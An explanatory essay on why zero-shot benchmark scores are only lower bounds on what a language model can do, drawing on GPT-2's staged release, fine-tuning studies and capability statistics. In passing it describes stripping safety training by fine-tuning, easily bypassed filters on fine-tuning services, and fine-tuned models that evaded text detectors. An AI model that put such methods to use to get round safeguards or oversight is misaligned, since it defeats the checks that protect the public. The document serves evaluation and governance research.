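# Zero-shot performance as a lower bound on what a model can do, and its use in release decisions

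## What a zero-shot score measures and why release decisions use it

A language model's zero-shot performance is its score on a task it was not trained for, with no worked examples in its input. A developer about to release a new model has little more than scores of roughly this kind to go on, because nobody outside has yet trained the model further, built software around it, or made a larger model with the same design. The usual reasoning, which goes back to OpenAI's staged release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, treats the score as a lower bound, meaning that the model's real ability is at least as high as the score and may be much higher. How reliable this reasoning is depends first on what the test measured.

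### One translation, four ways

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion of them. In pretraining, the network predicts each token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the right token a little more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage now takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

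Pretraining doesn't specifically target translation, but web pages contain scraps of it, and a network that has learned some French predicts those scraps better. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced GPT-2, gives examples from the training text, including a speaker who dislikes the word "perfume" and prefers the French "parfum". The researchers had deliberately removed non-English pages, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-2 still translated French into English better than several earlier systems that had learned without paired texts, which surprised its developers. After pretraining, nobody has a list of what a model can do, so developers have to test it to find some of its abilities.

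A user gives the model a prompt, which is text that the model continues token by token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter successor to GPT-2, and distinguished four ways of getting a task done. It illustrated them with English-to-French translation, using prompts that *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, reprints. Zero-shot use gives the model an instruction and the item to translate. One-shot use adds a single solved example before the item, and few-shot use adds several, all without changing the model's weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples or rewards. For a task like translation, it typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of English phrases paired with their French counterparts.

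| Use | What the model gets | Weights | GPT-3's English-to-French score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | "Translate English to French: cheese =>" | Unchanged | 25.2 |
| One-shot | The same, with "sea otter => loutre de mer" before the last item | Unchanged | 28.3 |
| Few-shot | The same, with several such pairs (64 in the scored test) | Unchanged | 32.6 |
| Fine-tuned | Many pairs as training data; afterwards a bare "cheese =>" is enough | Changed | Not tested |

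The scores are in BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's wording matches a human translation. They come from a standard set of sentences, not single words. Brown and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-3. The best system trained specifically for translation scored 45.6 on the same test. Because that was a different model, its score doesn't estimate how a fine-tuned GPT-3 would do, but it shows that scores above 32.6 were possible.

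On French-to-English translation, GPT-3 scored 21.2 zero-shot and 33.7 with one example in the prompt. One pair of sentences is unlikely to have taught the model French, so it probably already had the knowledge, and the example made clear what sort of text should come next. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) supports this explanation. It reports that a prompt with no examples, just the names of the two languages and a colon, did better on French-to-English than a prompt with ten examples in the style of the GPT-3 paper. This was a single task, chosen under limits of time and money, but the paper also reports that rewording the prompt improved most of GPT-3's worst zero-shot results. Examples don't always raise a score. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 got 76.2 percent zero-shot, 72.5 percent in a fill-in-the-blank format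 with one example, and 86.4 percent in that format with several.

A zero-shot score measures a model and a prompt together. Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* that it can be hard to tell whether the model or the prompt caused a poor result.

### How the word shifted

In 2019 "zero-shot" had a looser meaning. Radford and colleagues used it whenever the model had not been altered for the task, even if the prompt contained examples. Their translation prompts gave GPT-2 pairs of English and French sentences joined by an equals sign, then a new English sentence to translate. They also put sample questions and answers before the factual questions so that the model would pick up the short style of answer. For summaries they added only "TL;DR:" after the article, which would count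 as zero-shot under any definition. A year later, Brown and colleagues noted that this usage made the term ambiguous, and they reserved it for prompts without examples. Older figures therefore need relabelling before anyone compares them. GPT-2's 5 BLEU from English to French should be compared with GPT-3's few-shot 32.6, not its zero-shot 25.2.

A bigger change came from post-training, the training that developers do after pretraining. By 2022 several groups had found that fine-tuning a model on a large collection of tasks phrased as prompts improved its zero-shot scores on other tasks. Post-training has grown since then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes training on chosen examples and rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. It adds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and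 from extra computing at the time of use, rather than from size alone.

A model with that history has been trained on a great many tasks, perhaps including some very similar to the one in the test. Today's counterpart to the 2019 figure is the off-the-shelf score, which is the score a model gets as its developer trained it, with no further training for the task tested.

If a developer has already trained a model heavily on a task such as coding, the off-the-shelf score presumably includes some of the improvement that an outsider could once have added. But developers train models to refuse harmful tasks, and a refusal lowers the score without showing that the model lacks the ability. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) advise developers to estimate the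 difference between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them. They cite evidence that this difference grows with the size of the model.

Further training can also change which model scores best, so choosing a model by its zero-shot scores before fine-tuning can mean choosing the wrong one. Wang and colleagues trained models of several designs, each with more than 5 billion parameters, on 168 billion tokens and tested them on 30 datasets. Right after pretraining, the design that GPT-2 and GPT-3 share, which predicts the next token from the preceding ones, had the best zero-shot scores. After fine-tuning on 13 billion tokens from many tasks, models that had learned by filling in masked stretches of text scored higher.

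### Why developers rely on such scores

Developers use zero-shot scores in release decisions partly because they are convenient. A zero-shot test needs no labelled training data or fine-tuning, and a developer can repeat it on every new model. The scores also fit the way developers make safety decisions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the process at Google DeepMind. Staff first work out how somebody could do severe harm with a model and which abilities that would take. They then assemble tasks that stand in for those abilities and set a score threshold at which misuse becomes plausible. If the model scores below the threshold, the developer can argue that it lacks the ability to cause the harm and needs no special safeguards.

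Release decisions that use a zero-shot score treat a low score as permission to release the model. They rely mainly on the inference that if the testers could not get the model to do something, nobody could. Shah and colleagues call this inference naive on its own, since a bad actor may put in much more effort than the testers did.

### The same weights and a larger model

Concern about what others might later do covers two questions, and they call for different evidence.

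The same-weights question is how much anyone could get out of the model that already exists. Elicitation is any effort to get a model's best performance on a task, by prompting, scaffolding, more computing time or fine-tuning. Scaffolding is software that gives a model tools, memory, repeated attempts or a plan without changing its weights, such as a program that lets it browse the web and keep notes. Fine-tuning does change the weights, but it belongs under this question because it starts from the existing ones and avoids the cost of pretraining.

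The thing that elicitation aims at is latent capability, the best performance that a stated actor could get from a given set of weights with a stated budget. Actor and budget have to be part of the definition. With unlimited money, "fine-tuning" could mean overwriting the weights with those of a much better model, and the phrase would lose its sense. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of actor:

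- ordinary users, who leave the weights alone and rely on published tricks;
- skilled developers with a single machine and public fine-tuning tools;
- professional teams, able to fine-tune a model fully and build agents around it;
- well-resourced actors with expertise, data and computing power comparable to the developer's own.

They point out that these groups are connected, because once a professional team has removed a model's safeguards and published the modified model, an ordinary user only needs to download it.

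A model's latent capability can also grow while its weights stay the same, because fine-tuning methods and training data improve. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) reviews the ways in which fine-tuning was coming to need fewer resources. One method, low-rank adaptation, cut the number of parameters to train in GPT-3 by a factor of about 10,000 and seemed to perform about as well as training all of them. Combined with storing the weights at lower precision, it reduced the memory needed for fine-tuning fifteenfold. Better models also supply better training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples written by a stronger one. When Chan and colleagues wrote, researchers disagreed about how much such imitation adds.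 Some reported large gains in quality, while others argued that the outputs only looked better and were no more accurate.

The larger-model question is what a bigger model would do if someone trained it along the same lines. That model would have new weights, which require another pretraining run that few organisations can afford. Prompting or fine-tuning the present model can't answer the question directly, so researchers train models of several sizes and follow the trend. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) lists the corresponding difficulties separately: models sometimes have abilities that researchers have not noticed, and some abilities emerge only at greater scale, so testing small models gives little indication of them.

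Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and found that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often widened as the models grew. A developer who sees little gain from better prompting in a small model therefore cannot assume the same of a large one. For a release decision, though, what better prompting could get from a model is still a separate question from what a larger model could do. Publishing a model gives people whatever they can get from its weights, but it helps them build a larger one only indirectly, by showing that the approach works and perhaps how to repeat it.

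### Open weights and access through a server

The consequences of a wrong estimate depend on how a company releases the model. Open weights are model parameters published for download, which anyone can fine-tune and nobody can recall. A company can instead keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model through a website or a programming interface (API).

Suppose someone finds a prompting method, six months after a model's release, that makes it far better at breaking into computers. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can watch for the method, block it, limit the model to vetted users or withdraw the model. If the weights are public, the developer can't do any of this to copies people have already downloaded. It can publish a corrected version, but people can keep using the old one.

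The contrast between open and closed models is less sharp in practice. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through an API, and Chan and colleagues note that the filters on these services may be easy to get around. Someone could also steal the weights. Tse and colleagues observe that the largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which for now concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. Open weights also let outside researchers look for abilities and flaws that the developer missed.

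Even so, a developer can act on a mistake after discovering it only if the model is served. An estimate for a served model has to hold until the next correction, while one for open weights has to hold against every method that anyone later invents. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it, and should treat it as crossing a danger threshold at a lower measured score than a served model.

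Whoever decides on a release needs to know the most a model could do. Ordinary tests do not supply that figure, because they show only what the model did at least once. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a model can do, but cannot establish upper bounds or reliably forecast the abilities of future models. Tse and colleagues are more hopeful about tests in which the developer attacks its own weights as an adversary would, but they also accept that feeding a model inputs and scoring its outputs gives only a lower bound on the worst case.

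## GPT-2 in 2019 and what fine-tuning later showed

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it had little more than zero-shot lower bounds on what the model could do. It had tested the model without fine-tuning and had not yet studied thoroughly what fine-tuning would add. It published a paper and the smallest of four versions, but withheld the full model because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk. Over the next nine months it released the other three versions one at a time, and outside partners studied the largest ones before their public release.

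### The scores without fine-tuning

Many of the tests in the GPT-2 paper measure how well the model predicts text, which its developers trained it to do. On these tests, it beat the previous records on seven of eight datasets. Four other tests are closer to tasks people might give a language model, and Radford and colleagues ran all four without changing the model's weights.

CoQA tests reading comprehension by giving the model a document and a conversation about it, then having it answer the next question. The F1 score measures, from 0 to 100, how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of a human answer. Missing and extra words both lower the score. For summaries of news articles, ROUGE measures how many words and word sequences a summary shares with a human-written one. Translation scores are in BLEU, as before. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, an answer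 counts as correct only if it exactly matches a reference answer.

| Task | GPT-2 | Weak comparison | Strong comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (CoQA, F1) | 55 | Three of four baseline systems, at or below 55 | Best trained system, close to the human 89 |
| News summaries (average ROUGE) | 21.40 | Three random sentences from the article, 20.98 | Best trained system, 32.75 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 11.5 | Several earlier systems that learned without paired texts, below 11.5 | Best system of that kind, 33.5 |
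| Natural Questions (exact answers) | 4.1% | The commonest answer to each type of question, 1.0% | Systems that search documents, 30 to 50% |

The CoQA result looks the best of the four. GPT-2 used none of the more than 127,000 questions and answers that the baseline systems were trained on. But Radford and colleagues read through some of its answers and found that it often relied on simple tricks, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the document. So its F1 score of 55 is a lower bound on the score GPT-2 could reach on CoQA, but not on how well it understood the documents.

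GPT-2's summaries looked like summaries but often got details wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash. Copying the first three sentences of each article would have scored 31.55, ten points more than GPT-2. The comparison with stronger systems on Natural Questions is a little unfair, because those systems could look for answers in documents and GPT-2 had only its weights. Alec Radford, also working without documents, got 17 of 100 questions right, or 14 on a strict count.

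Radford and colleagues wrote in their closing discussion that a zero-shot score "establishes a baseline" for what GPT-2 might be able to do, but that it was "not clear where the ceiling is with finetuning". Fine-tuning had worked well on GPT-2's predecessor, GPT, which was a reason to expect a large gain. But GPT-2 uses only the text before a word, while Google's model BERT uses the text on both sides, and the researchers didn't know whether GPT-2's greater size and extra training data would make up for this. They planned to find out by fine-tuning it on two standard collections of language tasks. They also called GPT-2's zero-shot performance "still far from use-able" in practice. More training can make a useless model useful, so these remarks left open a very wide range of possible abilities.

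The paper also shows that a model's first score on a test can be too low, and that it can rise without any fine-tuning. On LAMBADA, the last-word test, GPT-2 at first got 52.66 percent. Most of its wrong answers were words that could have continued the sentence but not ended it. Adding a filter that excluded very common words raised accuracy to 63.24 percent. The quality of the summaries also depended on the prompt. Without the cue "TL;DR:" after the article, the average ROUGE score fell from 21.40 to 15.03, well below what random sentences get.

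Scores can also be too high if the training data contain the test material. Radford and colleagues checked for this contamination by searching their training text for every run of eight words in several of the test sets. On average, they found 3.2 percent of the runs, compared with 5.9 percent in the test sets' own official training sets. Excluding every LAMBADA example with any overlap lowered GPT-2's accuracy from 63.2 to 62.9 percent. For CoQA, the training data included about 15 percent of the documents from the news section, though none of the questions or answers, and the researchers estimated that this raised F1 by 0.5 to 1 point. Exact matching misses reworded copies, and they noted that looser matching would help. Still, contamination probably explains very little of these results, so they are reasonably reliable as lower bounds.

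### What OpenAI argued from

GPT-2 scored 4.1 percent on factual questions, which would not have led anyone to withhold it. OpenAI announced its decision to withhold the model in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), where it conceded that GPT-2's scores on such tasks were far below those of specialised systems. OpenAI based its case mainly on samples of the model's writing. GPT-2 could continue a given opening with prose that OpenAI judged close to human quality and coherent for a page or more.

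OpenAI had chosen the published samples by hand, though it believed they were fairly representative. It estimated that the model produced a reasonable text about half the time on subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. The model could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

The post also described fine-tuning GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, which let OpenAI specify the star rating and product category of the reviews the model generated. Anyone who wanted to post fake reviews in bulk would need that kind of control, so the demonstration was more relevant to judging misuse than a translation score was. But OpenAI did not report how good the reviews were or how much the fine-tuning had improved them.

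For the rest, OpenAI relied on expectation. It thought that scores would keep rising with more computing power and data, and that fine-tuning would help, though it admitted that "we have yet to do thorough experiments" on fine-tuning. Jack Clark (2024), who worked at OpenAI in 2019 and helped write the post, recalls in his newsletter, *Import AI 375*, how much the expectation about scaling mattered. He says that he and his colleagues had begun to study how abilities grow with size, and that when they looked at GPT-2 they also saw all the successors that somebody could build by scaling it up.

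OpenAI therefore worried both about what people could get the same weights to do and about what larger models could do. Withholding the weights could help only with the first concern, and only until someone else trained a copy. The published paper had already shown that the approach worked and improved with model size.

The post listed four malicious uses that OpenAI could imagine:

- writing misleading news articles;
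- impersonating people online;
- automating abusive or fake posts on social media;
- automating spam and phishing, which is the use of fraudulent messages to obtain passwords or money.

OpenAI presented the decision as an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It also acknowledged that some researchers were technically able to reproduce its results.

### The argument over withholding the model

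Many researchers reacted badly. According to Clark, people saw the decision as odd marketing, as an offence against academic norms and the openness in OpenAI's name, or as the work of young people making claims about a world they did not understand. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, published in the online AI magazine The Gradient, described the decision as the end of the company's love affair with open source. It placed GPT-2 among several recent models that researchers were adapting to other tasks, such as question answering. The critics had lost something real, because the fine-tuning that OpenAI feared by malicious users was also what made the weights valuable to everyone else.

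Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made the fullest case for release, though he did not quite endorse it. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), he estimated the cost of a copy by taking the computing that the first GPT had needed and multiplying it by ten for the larger model. He arrived at 80 graphics processors for a month, or about $50,000 at rental prices, and perhaps twice that with trial and error.

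A foreign government trying to influence an election could easily pay this, and Howard thought such a government was the most likely serious abuser. Withholding the weights would mainly keep them from people with less money, including many who might use the model to detect and answer disinformation. It would also leave the public with only a vague idea of what the technology could do.

Howard also thought withholding the model could help, because copying it would take at least a couple of months and people could use that time to prepare. He compared this with computer security, where someone who finds a flaw is expected to warn those affected before publishing the details. He rejected the complaint that GPT-2 was nothing new, arguing that the hard part of developing a technology is often showing that something can be done at all. He wrote that he didn't know whether OpenAI should release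 the model.

Eric Zelikman, a student at Stanford, defended the decision in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. His main worry was astroturfing, or faking popular support for a cause. Filling a website with fake comments takes short, varied and plausible text, so GPT-2's trouble staying consistent over a long passage hardly matters. He added that fake news had never needed to be consistent. This argument is stronger than a general appeal to what fine-tuning might do, because it rests on an ability the model already had.

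Zelikman also thought that the model's performance showed no sign of levelling off. He accepted that a copy would probably be online within months, and that the governments and large corporations with most to gain from misuse could build their own. He hoped the delay would give lawmakers time and give researchers practice in handling such decisions while the stakes were still fairly low. He suggested giving the model to non-profit institutions under contract for specific research. A few months later, OpenAI was sharing it with research partners on similar terms.

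### Releasing the model in stages

In May 2019 OpenAI adopted a staged release plan, under which it would publish the versions of GPT-2 from smallest to largest and study the effects of each before releasing the next. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the process, findings from smaller models were supposed to guide what the company did with larger ones.

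| Release | Parameters | Credibility of its news stories (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | Not tested |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of the organisation Politiwatch. OpenAI had each of the three larger models write 300 continuations of the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements and similar text, but nobody picked out the better stories. For each model, 200 people read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined these ratings into a single score. The smallest of the three models scored significantly lower than the other two, but the difference between those two,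 at 6.72 and 6.91, was not statistically significant.

In an earlier study, a person picked out the best samples, and 72 percent of one group of readers found the resulting articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. OpenAI said in August that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models, although it released the 774-million-parameter version in the same post. In November it cited the small rise in credibility score, from 6.72 to 6.91, as a reason to publish the full model, because doing so would add little to what people could already download.

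The November argument is sound for text the models write without fine-tuning, at least on the one subject the study used. It doesn't show that the two models would be as close after fine-tuning, which Kreps and McCain did not test. The average may also be the wrong measure. Solaiman and colleagues say the largest model's advantage lay mainly in its best stories. Nineteen of its 200 readers gave full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the next largest model. A difference of five readers could be chance, but a propagandist with time to choose would publish only the best stories.

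The delay became less effective as other groups built similar models. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. One student who had made a copy decided not to publish it after talking to other researchers, but a group of students published a similar model, partly to prove that it was possible. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer workable because a motivated actor could reproduce the results. OpenAI continued its staged release until November, partly to give others a complete example of the process.

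OpenAI also watched for misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found people discussing misuse, mostly in the weeks after the first announcement, but they showed little technical understanding. Later there was some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign of anyone writing the code. In November the company said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. As Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged, this is some evidence about amateurs but very little about governments or organised criminals, who don't plan on public forums. The evidence is also limited because the public did not have the full model for most of the nine months.

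### What fine-tuning added

OpenAI's partners provided some of the outside evidence on the question the paper had left open. The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 separately on texts from four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism-Leninism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. Each fine-tuned model's output quickly came to use the vocabulary of its sources and mostly matched their positions, and software that grouped the outputs by topic could clearly separate the four ideologies. In one lapse, a model produced several lines opposing the ideology it was trained on, apparently because its training text contained a long rebuttal of the opposing view. According to Solaiman and colleagues, the centre also confirmed that fine-tuning on narrower material tends to make GPT-2's text seem more human.

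The centre showed that fine-tuning could turn a general model into a source of propaganda for a chosen cause, which none of the paper's tests had measured. It was not yet known how convincing the propaganda was, because the centre had still to run its planned survey asking experts and ordinary readers whether they could tell the fake texts from real ones. Solaiman and colleagues also mention a separate team that had fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to write Yelp and Amazon reviews that people found convincing. This is perhaps the clearer warning, because OpenAI had released that version in February as the safe one.

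Fine-tuning also made GPT-2's text harder to detect. OpenAI tried a simple detector based on the original model's probabilities, which distinguished real from generated text with 83 to 85 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. When OpenAI fine-tuned the generating model on Amazon reviews without changing the detector, accuracy dropped to 76 percent. The Middlebury researchers saw a larger drop, in a small sample, when they ran their extremist texts through the detector of GROVER, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI.

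The effect was not universal, since the same GROVER detector reached 97 percent on the fake Amazon reviews from the smallest GPT-2. OpenAI later trained a better detector that caught the full model's text about 95 percent of the time. But the company thought a working system would need 99.9 percent or more, because a website that checks millions of genuine posts would otherwise flag too many of them by mistake.

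Neither the GPT-2 paper nor OpenAI's final report gives a score for a fine-tuned GPT-2 on CoQA, summarization, translation or Natural Questions, so neither shows the elicitation gap on those tasks. The closest comparison is with the best CoQA system of the time, which used BERT. The largest version of BERT was about the size of the second-smallest GPT-2. With training for the task, the BERT system came close to the human score of 89, while GPT-2 scored 55. The gap of about 34 points shows how much task training could achieve with the methods of early 2019. It isn't an estimate for GPT-2, because the two models process text differently, and Radford and colleagues had cited that difference as a reason to doubt how well fine-tuning GPT-2 would work.

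### Was the inference about capability right?

OpenAI had correctly inferred that GPT-2 could do more than its scores showed, and that larger models would do more still. Fine-tuning gave GPT-2 abilities that its developers had not measured, and made some of its writing more convincing and harder to detect. In 2020, the larger GPT-3 scored 33.7 BLEU translating French to English with one example in the prompt, while GPT-2 had scored 11.5 with several.

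OpenAI deserves only moderate credit for this, however, because hardly any result could have proved it wrong. The statement that GPT-2's CoQA score of 55 was a baseline with an unknown ceiling would have been true whether fine-tuning had raised the score to 57 or to 85, but those are very different models for a release decision. In February, OpenAI needed to know roughly how much fine-tuning would improve GPT-2 on tasks that mattered for misuse, and it had only one unmeasured demonstration with product reviews.

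By November 2019, most of what OpenAI had learned about fine-tuning weighed against releasing the full model. It published the model anyway because the increase in credibility over the previous version was small, others could build the same thing, and nobody appeared to be misusing the versions already out. These reasons suggest that release would do little additional harm, whether or not the limit of the model's abilities was low. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that it was still unclear how to compare two language models' potential for misuse, especially after fine-tuning.

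### Was the forecast of harm right?

The forecast of harm was much less accurate. Clark judged in June 2024 that everything on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with far better systems that came out much later. He also thought the effects had so far been less serious than he and his colleagues had expected. In his view, the most disruptive use of language models had been the mass production of low-grade text to earn money online, which was not on the list. His assessment is one participant's judgement rather than a count of incidents, but it is better evidence than the forum monitoring of 2019, because by 2024 anyone had been able to download and fine-tune the full GPT-2 for more than four years.

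Clark blames part of the error on the kind of attacker OpenAI had in mind. The staff asked what an evil OpenAI would do with the model, but few organisations have that much skill and money. Misuse spread once simple interfaces such as ChatGPT let untrained people use the technology. Solaiman and colleagues partly anticipated this in 2019. They wrote that it was still hard to make a language model produce convincing messages consistently without much human supervision. They also wrote that an easy public interface could one day put misuse within reach of unskilled people, though nobody could say exactly when.

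Knowing what a model can do therefore wasn't enough to predict how people would use it. GPT-2 could write a plausible paragraph about half the time on familiar subjects. Spammers need a tool that is cheap, reliable, and usable without knowledge of machine learning, and fine-tuning in 2019 required quite a lot of that knowledge.

It is harder to say whether the delay achieved anything. Clark suspects that it backfired, and that fewer people would have copied GPT-2 if OpenAI had just published it, because some of them wanted to prove the company wrong. That is a guess, and cheaper computing would have made copies easy in any case. He roughly estimates that a training run that cost about $50,000 in 2019 cost about $250 five years later, and he doubts that anyone can control a technology whose price falls that fast. However, the staged release did produce the Cornell and Middlebury studies and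 OpenAI's own work on detection, which might have come later or not at all if the company had put everything online in February.

Clark still stands by one recommendation in the original post, that governments should measure the progress of AI systems and monitor their effects on society. His sharpest criticism is about the evidence for individual misuses. OpenAI warned that people would use GPT-2 to impersonate others online but ran no experiment to test this. For fake news, it had a study comparing synthetic articles with real ones, which he thinks helped ground the discussion in fact.

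## When a score is a lower bound and when it is not

In 2019 OpenAI could call GPT-2's zero-shot scores a baseline without fine-tuning the model on any of the tasks, because a model's best performance is at least as good as its performance unchanged. This is guaranteed only for the same set of weights on the tested task, and it applies to the true success rate, which nobody observes directly.

### The argument and its conditions

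Take one set of weights, a task on which each attempt either succeeds or fails, and an actor with a stated budget. Let A be the set of elicitation methods the actor can afford, from better prompts to fine-tuning. Each method m has a true success rate s(m), the share of attempts that would succeed if the actor could go on trying forever. Latent capability, C, is the highest of these rates:

C = max s(m), over every m in A

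Using the model unchanged, with a plain instruction, is also a method. Call it z. The maximum of a set can't be smaller than any member of the set, so

s(z) ≤ C

The reasoning behind a lower bound applies to more than neural networks. A runner who can run a mile in seven minutes without a coach can do at least that well with the option of hiring one, because she can ignore the advice.

The actor must be able to use z, and sometimes only the developer can. For example, a developer may test a version of a model that it has not trained to refuse harmful requests, then sell access to a version that refuses them and has filters. The first version's score is a lower bound on what the developer's own staff, or a thief who copies those weights, can do with the model, but it may overstate what an ordinary customer can do.

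Even when the condition holds, the inequality applies only to the best available version of the model. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on medical notes, the new version may score lower on translation than the original did. C has not fallen, because the hospital still has the original file. The inequality also doesn't cover a larger model, which has different weights, so none of its uses belong to A. Larger models usually score higher, but that is an observed pattern with exceptions and doesn't follow from the inequality.

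The measured score is also only an estimate of s(z). On a 50-question test, a model with a true success rate of 20 percent will score 30 percent or more about one time in sixteen. A developer who tries many prompts and reports the best result is more likely to report such a lucky score. The bottom of the confidence interval is therefore a safer lower bound than the score.

The lower-bound argument does not connect the tested task to the harmful one. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that answers 60 percent of a standard set of cybersecurity questions. It will probably do about as well on further questions of the same kind, but a real attack may be harder than the questions, or it may allow approaches that the testers never thought of.

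Finally, as with GPT-2's scores, the inequality puts no limit on the size of the gap, which only experiments can narrow.

### What it means to have a capability

So far "capability" has meant a success rate, but a model can achieve a high success rate in ways that most people wouldn't call ability. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, approach this problem through philosophical work on what it means to say a person can do something. Their running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries.

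Kevin may judge one vase correctly by luck, or misjudge one because the room is badly lit, so neither result proves whether he can spot forgeries. A perfect record is also weak evidence if he had already seen every vase in the test and memorised which were fake, or if he was sorting them by condition and the forgeries happened to be the battered ones.

Harding and Sharadin say that a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, such as a suitable prompt, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at that task. Requiring reliability excludes lucky successes, and requiring only some set of conditions means that failure under a poor prompt doesn't show that the model can't do the task. The condition about attempts is meant to exclude memorised answers. Harding and Sharadin call making such an attempt "trying" for convenience and don't claim that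 the model has intentions.

They also propose a test for it. The output should change when a relevant part of the task changes, and stay the same when only irrelevant details do. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", replacing 23 with 24 should produce 58, and replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should still produce 57. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question would fail the first check.

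An evaluator who follows this account discards the outputs that weren't attempts and scores the rest. If a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and carries out nine of the other ten, its raw score is 9 percent, but its success rate when it tries is 90 percent. The raw score is the safer lower bound, because the ten requests it accepted may have been the easy ones. Harding and Sharadin similarly warn against claims about an ability that a model tries to use only on a narrow range of questions.

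Their account of fine-tuning is too narrow for a release decision. They treat a fine-tuned model as a different model because they see fine-tuning and training from scratch as differing only in degree. However, they count success after very little fine-tuning as indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) draws a similar line, calling a capability latent if prompting or steering the model can bring it out and absent if the model needs training to acquire it.

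A has to include fine-tuning, because a person who can add an "absent" ability for a few hundred dollars is as dangerous as one who can bring out a latent ability with a prompt. The distinction between latent and absent abilities still makes sense for studying what a network has learned.

Researchers also have to decide how reliably a model must succeed before they credit it with an ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) requires a minimum success rate under a stated computing budget, to separate steady ability from lucky guesses. No single minimum suits every harm. Harding and Sharadin note that for a harm like hate speech, it may be concerning if the model produces it in even one set of circumstances.

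### Guessing on multiple-choice questions

Many tests of dangerous knowledge use multiple-choice questions, which are cheap to mark. Suppose a model gets 40 percent of a set of four-option questions right. If it knows a share k of the answers and picks at random on the rest, then

k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.40

which gives k = 0.20. The model knows a fifth of the answers, and half of its correct answers are lucky guesses. The 40 percent is a perfectly good lower bound on what the model can score on four-option questions. But somebody trying to make a poison doesn't get four options to choose from, and for that purpose 20 percent is nearer the mark.

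A short test makes the estimate even less certain. With 100 questions, the 95 percent confidence interval for the score runs from about 30 to 50 percent, so the share of known answers could be anywhere from about 7 to 33 percent. The assumption that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly is also crude. A model that could always rule out two options and guessed between the other two would score about 50 percent without knowing any answer outright.

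### No successes in fifty trials

Now suppose the model tries a task 50 times and never succeeds. If its true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)^50. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

So the data are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 5.8 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of trials, a common shortcut called the rule of three, gives 6 percent.

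A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time will produce no successes in 50 trials about 60 percent of the time. That success rate can still matter if attempts take little effort, because someone who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

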